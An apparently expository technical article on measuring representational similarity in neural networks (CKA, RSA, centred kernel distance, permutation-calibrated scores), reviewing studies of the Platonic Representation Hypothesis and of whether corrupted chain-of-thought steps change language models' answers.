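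A comparison of whole layers of a language model includes every unit, so it doesn't need this second correction. The correction could matter when a comparison uses only some of a model's features, but the estimator assumes a random sample, and researchers usually select features for their importance.

### Centered kernel distance

Even Chun and colleagues' estimator retains some bias, because CKA divides one estimate by others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They study a distance that avoids the division:

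$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \langle k,k\rangle + \langle h,h\rangle - 2\langle k,h\rangle$$

Here $k$ and $h$ are the centred inner products in the two full populations, and the brackets average their product over pairs of inputs. This distance does have an unbiased estimator. With $M$ inputs, $N_X$ units from one system and $N_Y$ from the other, its variance is at most

$$C\big(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2\big), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N_X}+\frac{1}{N_Y}$$

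where $C$ depends on how extreme the units' responses can be. The rate does not worsen as the inputs become more complex, so estimating this distance for natural images is feasible. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units about equal, because adding more of one eventually stops helping.

A chain of thought is far from that balance. With eight sentences and 4,096 units in each system, $\epsilon$ is 0.1255, of which 0.125 comes from the number of sentences. Pooling sentences from many chains would reduce the error, but the score would then describe the whole collection rather than the one chain. Unlike CKA, the distance also changes when one system's activations double in size. Finally, the bound assumes independent samples, but each sentence in a chain follows from the ones before it.

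### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels usually produce similar activations in a network's early layers, even if its weights are random. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. On 20 photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained classifier and a version of it fine-tuned on similar photographs scored 0.95. Using only 20 photographs may have inflated both scores, but it doesn't explain why the random pair scored higher.

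Cui and colleagues correct for this by computing the inner products of the raw inputs, $K^0$, and removing the part of $K$ that a linear regression can predict from them:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}, \qquad K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

They do the same for the other system, remove negative eigenvalues, and compare what remains. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher. The correction also helped with text. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, they expected it to change less for languages that a classifier found harder to tell apart. The rank correlation between this measure of language similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it.

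In the earlier example of geography and arithmetic questions, CKA barely distinguished an explanation that retained a faint hint from one that omitted it. If we treat the subject of each question as the input structure and regress it out, the explanation with the hint scores 1. Nothing remains of the other explanation, so its score is undefined. In real activations, noise would remain after the regression and could produce a score by itself.

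The correction works less well in deeper layers, where the network has transformed the inputs more. Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish pairs of trained classifiers from pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they identified every trained pair with corrected CKA, but none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. In the last two blocks they identified none with either version, though the trained classifiers may really have differed there because they had learned different classes of images.

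When the items are sentences, the inherited similarity comes from shared words, names and numbers. Shen and colleagues derive both tables from the same sentences, so two sentences about the hypotenuse would probably look alike in both. An analyst could build $K^0$ from the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, and regress it out. But this could remove too much, because if a model really uses the hypotenuse in two steps, those steps should be similar in both tables, and the regression can't separate that similarity from the effect of repeating a word.

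### Bias from the order of events

The timing of an experiment can also produce a similarity pattern that looks like a finding. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed scans of people who made judgments about faces and houses. The task had 16 states, and some often followed certain others. RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, appeared to group the states into three categories that matched the task's structure. Cai and colleagues ran the same analysis on random noise and got nearly the same grouping. The similarities from noise explained 84% (±12%) of the variance in those from the real scans.

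The scanner measures a change in blood oxygen that lasts over 12 seconds, so the responses to successive states overlap. Researchers use regression to separate them, but the estimates for overlapping states have correlated errors. If $A$ is the matrix of expected responses over time, $U$ is the true covariance between the states' activity patterns and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise over time, the estimated patterns have covariance

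$$U + (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top \Sigma A\,(A^\top A)^{-1}$$

The second term depends only on the timing of the task and the noise. Skipping the regression doesn't solve the problem, because scans taken close together also have similar noise. Cai and colleagues labelled scans of resting people as if the people had been doing the task. The predicted bias explained 51% (±18%) of the variance in the resulting similarities.

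Randomising the order of the states reduces the bias. Where that isn't possible, researchers can compare patterns from separate scanning runs, whose noise is independent. Noise within each run still makes the similarities too low, however. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of RSA, which estimates $U$ directly from the scans without first estimating the patterns. The method greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

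Language models have no scanner noise or slow blood response, but their sentences still come in a fixed order that can't be randomised without changing the reasoning. Suppose two unrelated systems each change gradually over eight sentences. The similarity between sentences $i$ and $j$ is $0.8^{|i-j|}$ in one system and $0.5^{|i-j|}$ in the other. In both, sentences that are further apart are less similar, so the sentence pairs rank in the same order and Spearman RSA is exactly 1. Debiased CKA is 0.96, because the agreement lies outside the diagonal.

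The regression that removes input similarity can also remove the effect of position, if $K^0$ records how far apart the sentences are. But this can remove real shared structure too, because a faithful account of step-by-step reasoning should also change step by step.

Shared fluctuations cause a related problem. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that different brain regions had very similar RDMs when researchers used the same trials for both, but not when they used separate ones. The regions shared background activity unrelated to the stimuli. Two tables from the same run of a language model could similarly share the effects of a particular phrasing. Taking the second table from a paraphrase of the chain would be the nearest equivalent to using separate trials.

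### Outliers and dominant directions

A single unusual item can determine most of a CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with two identical copies of a centred representation and moved one item, $\hat x$, further and further away in one copy. They proved that CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

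For eight equally dissimilar sentences, the score drops from 1 to 0.38, although seven of the sentences still match perfectly.

If the same item is an outlier in both systems, the score rises. As the item moves away from the rest, its difference from them increasingly dominates each system's centred inner products, and CKA approaches 1 even if everything else is unrelated. This happens even if the item moves in different directions in the two systems. Davari and colleagues cite a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant images with similar characteristics caused the high CKA between later layers of large image classifiers. In a chain of thought, the outlier might be the only sentence that consists of an equation.

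Training can raise scores in this way even when no one specifies how. Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to increase the CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In the last hidden layer, some images from a single class had moved far from all the others.

Debiased CKA prevents a single shared outlier from systematically raising the score, because it excludes the diagonal, where the outlier's large squared length lies. With few sentences, though, the score becomes very noisy. Debiasing doesn't help if two outliers lie in the same direction within each system, since the large inner product between them is off the diagonal. A simple check is to leave out each sentence in turn, and then each pair, and see how much the score changes. Davari and colleagues also recommend using several metrics and plotting the representations.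 CKA with a narrow RBF kernel was unaffected when they moved a whole cluster of points, but they warn that this version may capture only trivial relationships.

A dominant direction, such as one that encodes a simple feature of the kind Lampinen and colleagues studied, can also raise the score, even without outliers. If half the sentences in a chain are equations and half are prose, and this difference dominates both tables, the CKA will be high regardless of what the equations are. An analyst can test for this by removing the largest principal component from both tables and recomputing the score. A large drop would mean that the match depended mostly on one distinction, which the analyst could identify by looking at which sentences it separates.

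## How does a permutation baseline correct a score?

A permutation baseline works with any metric, whereas most corrections for inflated scores suit only one metric or one cause of inflation. Debiasing, for example, removes the diagonal from CKA but doesn't correct neighbour overlap. To compute the baseline, the analyst shuffles the pairing between the two tables' rows and recomputes the score. Each table keeps its width and dominant directions, and only the correct pairing is lost. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores to expect from tables like these if the pairing carried no information.

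### Shuffling the pairs

The shuffle represents a specific null hypothesis: the two tables are unrelated, so every pairing of their rows was as likely as the one observed. Statisticians call rows that meet this condition exchangeable. If $s$ is the observed score and $s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(K)}$ are the scores from $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s\}}{K+1}$$

The added 1 counts the original pairing, which is one of the possible pairings. Without it, the p-value could be zero, and no finite number of shuffles can justify that. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

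With few items, even a perfect score may not be significant. In the earlier example of two geography and two arithmetic questions, the questions sit at the corners of a square. Suppose the tables for the explanation and the activations are identical, so that Pearson RSA is 1. Of the 24 ways to pair the rows, eight only rotate or reflect the square, which leaves every distance, and therefore the score, unchanged. The other 16 give a score of −0.5. The exact p-value is therefore 8/24, or 1/3.

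### Why RSA shuffles inputs and not distances

RSA correlates two lists of distances, but its permutation baseline should re-pair the questions rather than shuffle one of the lists. In the four-question example, two of the six distances are large, and only one of the 15 ways to choose which two agrees with the other system. Shuffling the distances would therefore give a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067, instead of 1/3. But 12 of the 15 arrangements could never result from re-pairing the four questions, so they are irrelevant to the null hypothesis.

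The distances are not independent observations. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* explains that each similarity depends on two response patterns, each of which also helps determine all its other similarities. A set of 92 images yields 4,186 distances from only 92 patterns. Shuffling the distances separately treats them as independent, which makes the null scores cluster too tightly around zero.

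The correct procedure dates from a 1967 paper by Nathan Mantel, and *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) sets out its steps. The analyst computes all pairwise distances in each system, multiplies the matching entries, and adds up the products. The analyst then shuffles the items of one system, recomputes its distances and the sum, and repeats this many times. Shuffling the items of an RDM reorders its rows and columns in the same way, so the analyst can reuse the original distances.

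Neuroscientists use the same test for RSA, usually with a correlation in place of the sum. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) call it stimulus-label randomisation in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. They used it on scans of four people because four was too few to test whether the match held across people in general. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* used the test on locations on a screen. It shuffled the location labels 1,000 times and counted the correlation between neural and physical distances as significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled correlations.

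The choice of metric still affects how often the test detects a real relation. According to *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013), Mantel's coefficient differs from the RV coefficient (an older name for linear CKA) mainly in lacking the centring step. The review cites simulations in which Mantel's test had less power than tests based on centred coefficients.

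### From a threshold to a calibrated score

A p-value measures the evidence that some relation exists, but not how strong the relation is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) therefore use the shuffled scores to rescale the observed one. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they sort the $K$ shuffled scores and the observed score together and take as the critical value $\tau$ the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level. For a metric with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

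$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

With 200 shuffles and a 5% level, $\tau$ is the 191st of 201 values. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.75 and the raw score is 0.80. The calibrated score is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20, so the raw score lies a fifth of the way from the critical value to a perfect match. If $\tau$ were 0.30, the same raw score would give a calibrated score of 0.71. A calibrated score of 0 means only that the raw score did not exceed the critical value, so a weak relation may still exist.

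Gröger and colleagues compared this formula with some alternatives. Subtracting the average shuffled score also removed the inflation, but then dividing by the standard deviation to get a z-score sometimes distorted the results. When chance alone puts CKA close to its maximum of 1, the shuffled scores are lopsided, so their standard deviation describes their spread poorly. The researchers recommend at least 200 shuffles, which take about 20 milliseconds for linear CKA between two layers on an ordinary graphics card because each shuffle only reorders an existing matrix.

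For some metrics, one can calculate the average shuffled score without shuffling. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for linear CKA:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two tables, which measure their effective numbers of directions. In the four-question example both are 2, so the average is 2/3. Averaging over all 24 pairings gives the same answer, because eight have a CKA of 1 and 16 have a CKA of 0.5. Debiased CKA averages exactly 0 after shuffling, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ whatever the activations are. With only a few items, it can therefore still be well above 0 by chance.

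Neighbour overlap has a simpler baseline. Each item has $n-1$ possible neighbours, and $k$ of them are its nearest neighbours in the first system. After a shuffle, any given neighbour in the second system has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being one of these, so the average overlap is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_k] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

With ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items, chance alone gives an average overlap of 0.0098. This value does not depend on the number of units, so wider models gain no advantage. It can still be high for a short chain of thought, such as 0.29 for eight sentences with two neighbours each.

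### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often do not know which layers of two models should match, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of those scores will be well above the average even if the models are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest scores tend to be higher.

A threshold calculated for a single pair of layers doesn't account for this search. If ten comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the previous one, so the actual chance is lower, but it is hard to say by how much.

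The solution is to repeat the whole search for the highest-scoring pair of layers in every shuffle. The analyst shuffles the items of one model once, applies the same new order to all its layers, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and keeps the maximum. The critical value comes from these maxima. Using the same order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Shuffling each layer separately would remove that resemblance and usually set the critical value too high.

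Gröger and colleagues tested this on pairs of artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. As they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, the highest raw CKA rose. The highest score still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum. When they calibrated the maximum itself, the number of layers made no difference. Calibration also needs to include any other choice that an analyst makes by looking at the scores, such as the number of neighbours or the part of an explanation to compare.

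### Reanalysing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One prediction is that a better language model will arrange captions more like a vision model arranges the corresponding images. Raw similarity scores do rise with capability, but more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth raise scores even between unrelated models.

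Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibrated scores. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs. For each pair they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They correlated these scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

| Metric | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
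|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs because that metric is slower to calibrate. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry "largely disappears", although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other.

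All 204 pairs were significantly similar at the 5% level, whether the metric was global or local. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with the 500 shuffles used. These tests leave little doubt that some similarity exists, so the dispute is about whether it grows with capability.

CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, by contrast, gave raw scores close to 1 but calibrated scores of about 0, and for most pairs of models the match was not significant. This version of CKA depends on the exact distances between close neighbours. The models seem to give captions or images the same neighbours, but at different distances.

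### What converges?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate scale from distance, the paper added a global metric that also ignores distances. The metric compares each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. With 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

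They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration, with 500 shuffles. Spanning-tree overlap generally increased with capability, as neighbour overlap did, and the two calibrated scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that fell as the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y|}{t}\right)$$

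where $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are the lengths after rescaling and $t$ is the tolerance. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half at $t=1$ and for a thousandth at $t=0.1$. At $t=0.1$ the calibrated neighbour score fell to 39% of its unweighted value and the spanning-tree score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a raw score. The more informative result is that the increase with capability also flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances.

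In October, Shi and colleagues questioned how well the spanning tree captures global structure. Every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs, but showed no clear trend with model size. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the local result and provides only weak evidence of global convergence.

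Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration of CKA. The average shuffled CKA is highest in the layers with the most effective directions, so those layers set the threshold for the maximum score, even if the best real match is elsewhere. In an invented example, a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.29. A larger model has a best score of 0.55, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.50, so its calibrated score is 0.10. The correction still limits false positives, but it can reverse the models' ranking.

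Shi and colleagues found something similar in real models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models. Calibrating the maximum changed this trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. These results seem a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, but the evidence is limited because two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be significant.

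The two analyses disagree more sharply about debiased CKA. Its average after shuffling is zero in every layer, so calibration should have little effect on its trend. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Some of the difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues correlated scores with capability across all the models, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family. Clipping extreme activation values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues did, also affects the trend. With clipping, CKA at the middle layers of BLOOMZ had a trend of 0.70 after subtracting its chance level. Without clipping, the trend was −1.00.

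Even neighbour overlap, which survives calibration, is low in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model on the 1,024 captioned images, with ten neighbours per item. That is almost 14 times the chance level, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ between the models. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images instead, the overlap fell to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might now find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

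Shi and colleagues point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the comparison becomes more demanding. This explains at least part of the fall. But the overlap between copies of the same language model trained from different random starting points stayed almost constant as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail, and that beating chance by a large factor is not evidence of convergence.

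### Ordered and clustered items

Shuffling is valid only if the items are exchangeable, and the sentences of a chain of thought usually are not. In the earlier example, two unrelated systems both change gradually over eight sentences, and the Spearman RSA between them is 1. Only two of the 40,320 possible orders, the original and its reverse, give a score that high, so the p-value is 0.00005 even though the systems share nothing except gradual change.

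Ecologists have a similar problem with Mantel's test, since nearby sites tend to have both similar climates and similar species. The 2013 literature review cites reports of a high false-positive rate. A partial version of the test controls for a third set of distances, such as those between sites, but *Dismantling the Mantel tests* points out that it uses the same permutation procedure. It therefore still compares an ordered sequence with shuffled ones.

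A restricted shuffle preserves the structure that unrelated systems would also have. In a sequence of sentences, for example, the analyst can shift every sentence by the same number of places and move those that fall off the end back to the start. This keeps most neighbouring sentences together. But eight sentences have only eight such shifts, including the original, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/8. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 20 sentences.

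When items are clustered, Gröger and colleagues suggest shuffling within clusters or swapping whole clusters. Suppose a dataset has ten questions about each of 50 passages. Both tables may group the questions by passage, and comparing the score with an unrestricted shuffle will detect this grouping. Swapping whole passages tests whether the two systems arrange the passages alike, while shuffling the questions within each passage tests whether they agree about anything beyond which passage each question belongs to.

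### What a significant result leaves open

A significant result is evidence that the two tables are related, but it doesn't show how. A single item that is an outlier in both tables can be enough to produce one. With eight sentences, one shuffle in eight matches the outlier in one table with the outlier in the other, which keeps the p-value high. With 1,024 items, only one shuffle in 1,024 does, so the p-value can be very low even when the similarity comes from one item.

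Even networks with random weights can also pass the test, because their activations can be similar simply by reflecting the same inputs. Shuffling the inputs breaks this similarity, so the p-value is low. The low p-value is correct, since the activations are related through the inputs, but it is not evidence that the networks learned anything in common.

The same is true of the earlier example in which the activations separate geography from arithmetic questions and the table for the explanations records only their length. With 20 questions on each subject, an unrestricted shuffle will almost certainly give a significant result, but only because both tables depend on the subject. If the analyst shuffles the questions only within each subject, every shuffled table keeps the difference in length between subjects, and the observed score is no longer unusually high compared with the shuffled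 scores. The main problem in designing null models for explanations is choosing which relations to preserve.

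## Do language models with similar activations reason alike?

Two language models that represent a set of problems similarly might also solve them similarly. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA and HellaSwag (common sense). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For the main analysis, they computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. The scores therefore cover how models process a question and leave out any chain of thought.

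### Problems that most models fail

CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was similar when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They call this a difficulty inversion, because one would expect models to agree most on problems they solve if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis were true. In mathematics, the pattern was reversed, with CKA at 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

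They cite Murphy and colleagues' warning about the ordinary estimator of CKA, but used it instead of the debiased one. They argue that centring the activations and checking neighbour overlap reduce the estimator's upward bias, but centring is already part of CKA and leaves that bias in place. The debiased estimator was available, and *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) used it to compare language models' embeddings with reference embeddings.

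Even so, inflation from wide activations probably doesn't explain the overall inversion. If $\gamma$ is the same for both groups, the earlier formula for unrelated systems, $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$, implies that the difference in group size (201 against 224 problems) can account for at most 0.027 of the 0.067 gap. Neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), and its chance level with five neighbours is only about 0.02. The inversion appeared again in four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The hard group was larger in that comparison (173 problems against 100), so inflation would have reduced the inversion.

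The mix of problems in each group is a bigger concern. Questions from the four benchmarks look different, so almost any model will separate them. A group with a more even mix could score higher for that reason alone. Within single benchmarks, the gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for TruthfulQA, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics. These gaps average only 0.02, so much of the overall gap may come from the mix.

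The groups within a benchmark are also small, averaging about 50 problems, which makes inflation matter more. Unrelated systems with 50 effective directions would score 0.71 on 20 problems and 0.33 on 100. If few science problems were hard and few mathematics problems were easy, inflation could produce both the inversion in science and its reversal in mathematics. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, about what unrelated systems with 50 effective directions would score on five problems.

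Usama and Chang think that hard problems spread attention more widely and so make each model's computation less distinctive. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved (the correlations between spread and the number of models that solved a problem were −0.41 to −0.48). But attention can also spread further in longer prompts, so prompt length could explain these correlations.

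In a comparison more relevant to shared reasoning, Usama and Chang split the problems for each pair of models by whether the two models gave the same answer. CKA was higher where the answers differed (0.951 against 0.906), and this held for 83 of the 91 pairs. The sets varied in size, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result does not support the idea that similar activations lead to similar answers.

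### Early and late layers

Usama and Chang also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from each layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers before the probe first beat chance "pre-decision" and the rest "post-decision". Average CKA between models was 0.875 in pre-decision layers and 0.274 in post-decision layers. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

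The first layer where a probe can predict success is not necessarily where the model determines its answer. The size of the drop is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, which give a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones. Even a real drop would be weak evidence of different reasoning. Braun and colleagues showed that networks that compute the same function can have very different geometries. The last layers prepare the next token, so two models could also diverge there just because one starts its response with "The answer is" and the other gives the answer immediately.

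### Untrained models

Perhaps the most surprising result is that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the same order with CKA but the opposite with neighbour overlap:

| Study | Metric | Trained pairs | Untrained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | Linear CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
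| Usama and Chang | Neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Procrustes | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity between models to their shared architecture and conclude that training makes them less similar. Wide activations can't fully explain the untrained score, because neighbour overlap was also high, and chance would give only 0.006 on 800 problems. The similarity seems more likely to come from the inputs, as in the random image classifiers that Cui and colleagues studied. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so its activations at the last token are roughly an average over the words of the prompt. Two prompts that share many words will then have similar activations in any such model. Training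 teaches each model to weight some words more than others, and different models may weight them differently.

Usama and Chang add that CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and take this as a sign that similarity emerges through learning. A more likely reason is that every prompt ended with the same token. Its embedding would then be the same for all 800 problems, and centring would reduce it to zero, leaving nothing to compare.

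Cárdenas Piepereit's result probably has a different cause. It comes from only two models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, compared on at most 48 words or short concepts. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that a few very large activations dominate the trained models and distort CKA, which could explain the low trained score. The high untrained score may be inflated, since unrelated systems with about 200 effective directions would reach 0.81 on 48 items, and the neighbour overlap was close to zero. By contrast, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained encoders were 30 to 100 times more aligned than their randomly initialised counterparts. So whether training makes models more alike seems to depend on the models, the inputs and the metric.

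### Does shared information affect the answer?

Usama and Chang next tested whether models encode information about their own success in similar ways. They trained a probe on one model to predict which problems that model would get right, then applied the probe to a second model. They do not explain how a probe fitted to one model's units works on a model with a different number of units. The probes were right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Even that gain need not reflect anything about reasoning, because if most models do better on some benchmarks than others, a probe could transfer by recognising which benchmark a problem came from.

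Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on and checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed in 1.5% of cases, but this figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved. If every model took part, that is about one answer in 70. In a larger test of eight models, with 60 to 100 problems each, 5.5% of answers changed on average. They conclude that the shared information plays almost no causal role.

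The larger test suggests that the models hardly needed these directions. But the directions predict whether a model will answer correctly, not which answer it will give. A model could represent a question as difficult without using that fact to choose between options A and B. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about whether models use other information they share, such as the numbers in the question.

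### Corrupting a step in the chain

Ye and colleagues examined written reasoning directly. Besides applying RSA to intact and corrupted chains, they measured how much confidence in the right answer the model lost because of the corruption. Let $m$ be the margin by which the correct answer's token outscores every other token. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100\times\frac{m_{\text{intact}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{intact}}|}$$

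NLDD is 50 if the margin falls from 4 to 2, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by the typical spread of the model's scores to compare models, but the spread cancels out of the formula.

The experiments used three models and three tasks, with 100 examples per task. In Dyck-n, the model reads a string of brackets and names the one that must close next. In PrOntoQA, it applies invented rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" and answers true or false. In GSM8K, it solves grade-school math word problems.

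| Task | DeepSeek-Coder, NLDD | DeepSeek-Coder, RSA | Llama, NLDD | Llama, RSA | Gemma, NLDD | Gemma, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n | 8.0 | 0.481 | 0.6 | 0.436 | 12.4 | 0.422 |
| PrOntoQA | 84.3 | 0.176 | 20.6 | 0.228 | −52.5 | 0.254 |
| GSM8K | 96.1 | 0.560 | 96.7 | 0.548 | 61.5 | 0.568 |

These figures follow the paper's tables. Its text swaps Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA.

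The task accounts for about 97% of the variance in RSA across the nine combinations, but only about half the variance in NLDD. On PrOntoQA, corrupting a step greatly reduced DeepSeek-Coder's confidence and increased Gemma's, yet the two models' RSA scores differ by less than 0.08. A researcher could tell from RSA alone which task a model was doing, but not whether its answer depended on the reasoning.

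Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it had worked out the answer without its chain, which only interfered. The corruption itself may have contributed. Their example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and if many of the correct answers were "False", a negative statement might make the model more likely to give them.

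On Dyck-n, Gemma got every answer wrong, but a probe could read the number of open brackets from its activations with 82% accuracy. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the model represented the problem correctly but couldn't turn that into an answer. However, each step of the chain includes the number of open brackets ("depth 4"), and the probe used activations from the end of the step, so it may have detected the number the model had just written. The number of open brackets also doesn't determine which kind must close next. And Ye and colleagues say that they calculated NLDD only for examples that the model answered correctly, which contradicts their reported score of 12.4 at 0% accuracy.

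Their interpretation of RSA also shifts. In describing the method, they say that high RSA means internal states "remain sensitive to changes in reasoning". They then say that high RSA in early layers suggests fixed representations that ignore such changes, and that high RSA in later layers suggests the reasoning steps are irrelevant. In the results, they take stable RSA as a sign that the model is still following the logic of the task. But a model that follows the logic should represent "15 × 2 = 30" and "15 × 2 = 32" differently, which would lower RSA. They measured RSA only at the middle layer, so the results can't show which interpretation is right.

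The two chains also share most of their text. They are identical before the corrupted step, and their activations are too, because these models process text from left to right. Any window of tokens before the change therefore has an RSA of exactly 1, however the model reasons. The much lower averages in the table presumably come from positions at or after the change, where the corrupted chain soon ends and the intact one continues. RSA at those positions partly measures whether the two chains happen to have similar words in the same place. Ye and colleagues also wrote paraphrases that preserved each step's meaning, which would make a useful comparison. If a paraphrase lowered RSA as much as an error did, the drop would reflect wording.

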